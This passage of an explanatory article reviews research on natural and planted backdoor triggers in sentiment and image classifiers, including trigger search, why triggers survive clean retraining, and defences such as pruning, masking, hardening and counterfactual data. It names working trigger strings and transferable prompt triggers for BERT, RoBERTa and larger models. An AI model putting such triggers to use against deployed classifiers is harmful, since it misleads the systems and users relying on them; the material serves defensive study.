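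The argument concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Reviewers could all have started writing "cf" in their negative reviews by coincidence, but that is very unlikely. A detector can still be useful if its assumptions fit most real attacks, as the TrojAI results show. The argument also applies only to an inspector who has nothing but the dataset or the model. If the publisher releases both the training reviews and the training procedure, users can retrain the classifier several times and see whether the trigger comes back. If it never does, they have reason to suspect that someone altered the published weights. If it does, the cause is probably in the reviews or in the language model the training started from, and they can check both for tampering.

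## Why natural backdoors persist and what removes them

A natural backdoor can persist because people keep downloading the model that contains it, because further training on clean data leaves it in place, or because methods built to remove planted backdoors don't work on it.

Natural backdoors persist in a published classifier because it is a file of fixed weights, so a trigger that worked in 2022 works on every copy today. TextAttack rarely updates its models, and a new version would not change the copies that companies have already built into their products. Anyone who publishes a trigger word for such a model lets attackers use it against every system that runs the file, until its owner replaces the file.

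Owners can keep the model and train it further, or train a new one from scratch. When Tao and colleagues retrained an image classifier from scratch, triggers made for the original usually still worked. They infer that a normal training procedure cannot remove the features these triggers exploit.

### Why clean data leaves the trigger in place

Tao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why removal methods fail. These methods try to delete abnormal behaviour while preserving the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. A natural trigger works through features that the model learned from ordinary inputs, so a method that preserves those features also preserves the trigger.

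In the earlier formula for planted triggers, the effect of clean training on a trigger is proportional to the gradient of the loss on clean inputs. Near the end of training, this gradient is close to zero on average, so a few more passes through the same data hardly affect the trigger, whether it is planted or natural. Planted and natural triggers should behave differently after something disturbs the weights, such as a high learning rate or the deletion of some neurons. Clean reviews don't contain the planted trigger "cf", so training on them doesn't restore the model's response to it, and harsher fine-tuning did weaken that trigger. If a natural trigger relies on features that help to label ordinary reviews, clean training will rebuild those features.

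This account fits "compelling refreshing refreshing" better than "tomatoes". The first trigger would persist because clean data supports it, since any sentiment classifier has to learn that "refreshing" is praise. "Tomatoes" would persist because few clean reviews contain the word, so there is little to correct a mistaken response to it. Adding a modest number of suitable reviews should easily remove the "tomatoes" trigger, but not the other.

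### Pruning and masking image classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested backdoor removal only on images. One method, Fine-pruning, feeds clean images through a network, deletes the neurons that respond weakly to them, and trains the remaining network on a small set of clean images. It relies on planted triggers using neurons that clean images barely activate.

They applied it to their CIFAR-10 classifiers, kept the accuracy loss below 2%, and searched each pruned model for new triggers. Patch triggers succeeded about as often as before pruning. Feature-space triggers succeeded slightly less often, with a larger drop in one VGG-19 model that was already less vulnerable.

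Because they searched again after pruning, the result shows that the pruned models were still easy to exploit, but not whether any particular patch survived. Whether the models remain exploitable matters more to a defender, since an attacker can repeat the search too. The limit on lost accuracy probably contributed to the failure. If a trigger uses neurons that the classifier needs for its ordinary work, pruning can't delete many of them without exceeding that limit.

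Tao and colleagues report similar observations for two other methods, without giving figures. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes the neurons that most easily cause errors when disturbed. Neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate the internal activity of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Both methods use clean data to decide what to keep, so the same explanation would apply to them.

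PatchCleanser leaves the network unchanged and tries to cover the trigger in each picture. It places a black mask at every position in turn and compares the predictions. It accepts the answer if they agree and otherwise adds a second mask, assuming that some combination will hide the trigger but not the object. The method certified only 0.20% of pictures with natural patch triggers, and none with the other three kinds of trigger that Tao and colleagues tried.

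They explain that natural triggers can cover a large area, and a mask big enough to hide them also hides the object. This clearly applies to filters. It can also apply to patches, because the trigger search limits how many pixels change but doesn't have to keep them together.

A word trigger is easier to cover. Suppose a positive review of 127 words contains "tomatoes" and the classifier labels it negative. Deleting each word in turn gives 127 copies, and the classifier labels only the one without "tomatoes" positive. Deleting a second word from that copy gives 126 more. If the classifier labels all of those positive too, "tomatoes" alone was evidently controlling the label, and the defender has found it in 253 runs. The method would make mistakes on short reviews whose meaning depends on one word, such as "not". It would also work poorly on ten-word triggers, because deleting ten words from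 a 40-word review removes a quarter of the text.

### Model hardening

Clean data rarely contradicts a natural trigger, so the obvious remedy is to create data that does. Model hardening searches for a trigger that works on the current model, adds it to training inputs, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them. It then searches again, because the old trigger may no longer be the best one. In simplified form, training minimises

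E[L(f(x), y) + L(f(g(x)), y)],

where g is the trigger that currently works best and y is the correct label. Clean training includes only the first term.

Tao and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using an existing hardening program, MOTH, with their own trigger searches. They hardened one copy with patch triggers and another with feature-space triggers. According to the 2022 version of their study, they measured the success rates using triggers they generated for each hardened model.

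| | Original | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature-space triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic patch (changes place and pattern) | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware pattern | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite (mixes two pictures) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
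| DFST (changes style) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

The patch result is probably better than it looks. The original 94.99% matches the rate for a ResNet-18 model in the paper's main results, which count the whole test set. A tenth of those pictures already belong to the target class. Among the rest, hardening cut the share that flips to the target class from about 94% to about 19%. The 0.00% for filters is harder to interpret. Even a filter with no effect would leave the pictures that belong to the target class with that label, so a rate of zero over the whole test set would be odd. It may mean the search found no usable filter.

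Hardening lowered accuracy by two points or less, but training on patches helped little against style changes, and training on feature-space triggers helped little against patches. Composite triggers still worked in every case, though this failure matters least because a human might relabel those pictures too. The evidence is also limited to a single original model.

An owner can harden a model without knowing whether somebody planted its triggers or they arose naturally. *DECK* (2022), which extends the method to triggers that alter the whole picture, treats planted and natural triggers alike. In a clean model, the colour tones of pictures with generated triggers resembled those of the target class, which suggests that the model relied too heavily on colour.

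### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same principle, but computes a separate small change for each input instead of one trigger for all inputs. As described earlier, only the most strongly protected of five ImageNet models resisted patch triggers within the size limit, and that protection lowered its accuracy by about 20 points.

Feature-space triggers gave inconsistent results. In a model trained to resist perturbations of length 1.0, their success rate fell to 20.00%, and accuracy fell by about 5 points, to 70.43%. In a model trained to resist perturbations of length 3.0, the success rate was 60.00%. Stronger protection against small pixel changes evidently doesn't guarantee more protection against a change of style. With only one result for each model, it is also possible that the search was luckier on one than on the other.

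These losses of 5 to 20 points are much larger than the loss from hardening, but the hardening test used CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same network and measure the same triggers.

### Hardening a sentiment classifier

The closest equivalent for text comes from Arockiaraj and colleagues, who tried to protect a classifier trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In each round, they searched the current classifier for triggers that turn negative sentences positive, added them to a growing collection, put triggers from that collection in front of training sentences, and trained for up to five more passes. The 100 rounds took about two hours. Their final results on the development sentences were as follows:

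| Sentences used for retraining | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 82.47% | 3.04% |
| Originals, plus triggers on 60% of the data | 78.74% | 32.94% |
| Originals, plus triggers on all of the data | 78.03% | 32.94% |
| Only sentences with triggers | 83.88% | 48.83% |

The abstract gives the starting accuracy as 12%, but that figure comes from a separate attack experiment with fluent triggers. The table starts from 3.04%, so the improvement is larger than the abstract suggests. Even so, the best classifier mislabelled about half of the negative sentences when they carried a trigger.

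Arockiaraj and colleagues say they generated the trigger for this test with the usual search, so the final figure appears to come from a new trigger found after retraining. If so, many triggers remained after 100 rounds of finding and correcting them. Longer training might help further, since the best setting in their 20-round trials reached only 23.13%.

The 48.83% may overstate how well the method works in general, because the triggers were always at the start of the sentence. A classifier trained only on sentences with triggers can learn to discount the first few words of any sentence without learning anything about the triggers. This classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences didn't fall, so it can't have ignored the opening completely. Moving the trigger to the end of the sentence would be an easy way to check.

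The choice of triggers also affects what the classifier learns. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed opinion words, so retraining teaches the model to keep calling a sentence negative after three words of strong praise are added. That label is often correct, but a human reader might hesitate over it in an 11-word sentence. Some of the answers still counted as errors may therefore be reasonable. Repeating the experiment with the ban on sentiment words would be more informative about triggers like "tomatoes".

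New training data can correct a fault that came from the network's design or from pre-training. The improvement therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the weakness came from the dataset and not from the model.

### Rewriting the reviews

Another remedy is meant to remove misleading correlations before a trigger search can exploit them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to rewrite IMDB reviews, reversing the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. A negative review of a horror film, for example, becomes a positive review of a horror film, so genre no longer predicts the label when the original and rewritten reviews are combined.

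The effect on a single word is easy to calculate. Suppose n₋ negative and n₊ positive reviews contain it, each review gets one rewritten version with the opposite label, and the workers keep the word in a share k of the versions. The combined data then contains the word in

n₋ + k·n₊ negative reviews and n₊ + k·n₋ positive ones.

The invented word from the discussion of dataset bias appears in 36 negative reviews and 4 positive ones. With a k of 0.9, those counts become 39.6 and 36.4, so the negative share falls from 90% to 52%. But workers replace the words that carry the sentiment, which is why Gardner and colleagues found that the edited reviews had much the same word-label correlations as the originals. The method should therefore weaken the correlation for "tomatoes" more than for "refreshing".

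However, a serious limitation of rewriting is that it covers few reviews. The rewriting project produced about 2,500. In a collection of 25,000, rewriting a random tenth would reach only about four of the 40 reviews that contain the invented word, and about 83% of the reviews containing the word would still be negative.

Kaushik and colleagues measured how well the resulting classifiers handled rewritten reviews. The figures are for a bidirectional LSTM.

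| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The model trained on originals did little better than chance on the rewritten reviews, so it must have relied heavily on parts of the text that the workers left unchanged. Training on both sets corrected most of this without lowering accuracy on the originals. BERT lost less accuracy on the rewritten reviews, so a downloaded transformer may gain less from this training. These tests used whole, coherent reviews and didn't search for trigger words, so a classifier could do well on them and still respond to a trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

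Programs can rewrite reviews more cheaply than paid workers can. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a method that fits a simple classifier to the reviews and uses the terms most strongly correlated with the labels to generate new versions. A program could cover an entire training set, including the few reviews containing a rare word, which workers would probably miss. But if the program treats a misleading term as a genuine sign of sentiment, the new versions could preserve the bias.

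Relying on rewritten texts also faces a theoretical objection. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) considers a classifier that judges whether product reviews are helpful, for which the reviewer's sentiment should be irrelevant. Rewriting a helpful review in a negative tone and keeping the label "helpful" forces the classifier to treat those two versions alike, but doesn't guarantee that tone will be irrelevant for other reviews. Hardening with triggers has the same weakness because it also changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the label. This may be why Arockiaraj and colleagues kept finding new triggers.

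### Giving less weight to easy examples

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, change how much each training example counts. They assume that some of the data may be poisoned, and that a planted trigger is much easier to learn than sentiment. During fine-tuning they attach a small second classifier, called a honeypot, to one of the language model's lowest layers, where the representation contains plenty of information about individual words but little about the meaning of the whole text. The honeypot quickly learns the trigger. They then exclude the examples that are easy for the honeypot from the main classifier's training, and discard the honeypot afterward.

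The decision depends on the ratio

W(x) = (honeypot's loss on x) / (main classifier's recent average loss on x).

If the honeypot has a loss of 0.05 on an example and the main classifier's average loss is 0.5, W is 0.1. When W is below a set threshold, the example has no influence on that training step. Tang and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, IMDB and a collection of offensive posts. They report that it cut the success rate of attacks that use an unusual style or sentence structure as the trigger to about 20%, compared with 60% for the best earlier defence.

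Those triggers were planted, and natural ones may be too rare for the honeypot to catch. In one experiment, 5% of the SST-2 training examples contained the trigger "bb". A word that appears in 40 of 25,000 reviews is in only 0.16% of them. On clean data, the honeypot would more likely learn obvious opinion words and cause the main classifier to skip easy-to-label reviews. That might make the classifier less sensitive to "compelling refreshing refreshing" but also less accurate. To find out, someone would have to train classifiers on clean reviews with and without the honeypot, then search both for triggers.

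### Triggers that come from the language model

Changing the labelled reviews cannot remove a weakness that the language model already had. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses in RoBERTa-large before it had seen any labelled reviews. They hid words in 512 examples of Wikipedia text and searched for short strings that made the model worst at guessing the hidden words.

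Xu and colleagues then tried these strings on classifiers that use prompts, which turn sentiment classification back into the pre-training task of filling in missing words. The program adds a phrase such as "It was a ___ movie" to the review, and the word the model picks for the blank determines the label, with "good" meaning positive and "bad" meaning negative. They fine-tuned the model on only 16 reviews per label, so it stayed close to the original language model.

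The table gives the share of correctly labelled texts that changed label, averaged over four prompts. Xu and colleagues found all the triggers on RoBERTa and reused them on BERT-large.

| Inserted tokens | IMDB, RoBERTa | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | SST, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random words | 6.0% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 3-token triggers | 19.4% | 26.1% | 13.9% | 45.8% |
| 5 random words | 8.1% | 33.0% | – | – |
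| 5-token triggers | 50.2% | 57.8% | 14.2% | 47.6% |

This study includes a random-word control, which the other sentiment studies lack. Five random words changed a third of the SST labels. The triggers exceeded the random-word rate by about 25 percentage points on SST and 42 points on the longer IMDB reviews, so part of the weakness comes from the language model.

These rates can't be compared with the rate for "tomatoes", because Xu and colleagues used three triggers at a time and counted a success if any of them changed the label. The best single trigger must account for at least a third of the successes, which guarantees a rate of only about 17% on IMDB. Results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the five-token triggers on IMDB. Triggers that Xu and colleagues planted during pre-training were far more reliable, working on 98% of IMDB reviews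 and nearly all SST sentences.

Many of the triggers look like fragments of web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues attribute them to poorly cleaned internet text in the pre-training data. This is plausible, but they infer it from the wording of the triggers. Testing it directly would require pre-training the model again without such fragments, which is expensive.

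They also report that conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, with a new output layer in place of the prompt, are not vulnerable to triggers found this way. The TextAttack models that Tao and colleagues searched are conventionally fine-tuned, so the results don't explain "tomatoes", although fine-tuning could still build on an association the word acquired in pre-training.

*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) extends the search to produce more readable triggers by adding a loss term that rewards each token for being likely to follow the ones before it. Xu and Wang report higher success rates than the earlier method on prompt-based RoBERTa classifiers, and report that the triggers also work on BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo. These models share few design details, so the triggers may transfer because the models were pre-trained on some of the same text, or because any inserted phrase tends to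 disturb a prompt.

Comparing copies of one language model fine-tuned on different reviews, as suggested earlier, would help show whether a trigger comes from the language model or from the reviews. The comparison would also need a second set of classifiers, fine-tuned on the same reviews but starting from different language models. If "tomatoes" worked as a trigger only in classifiers built on the same language model, better reviews would be unlikely to remove it, and the publisher would have to change the starting model or train against the trigger directly.
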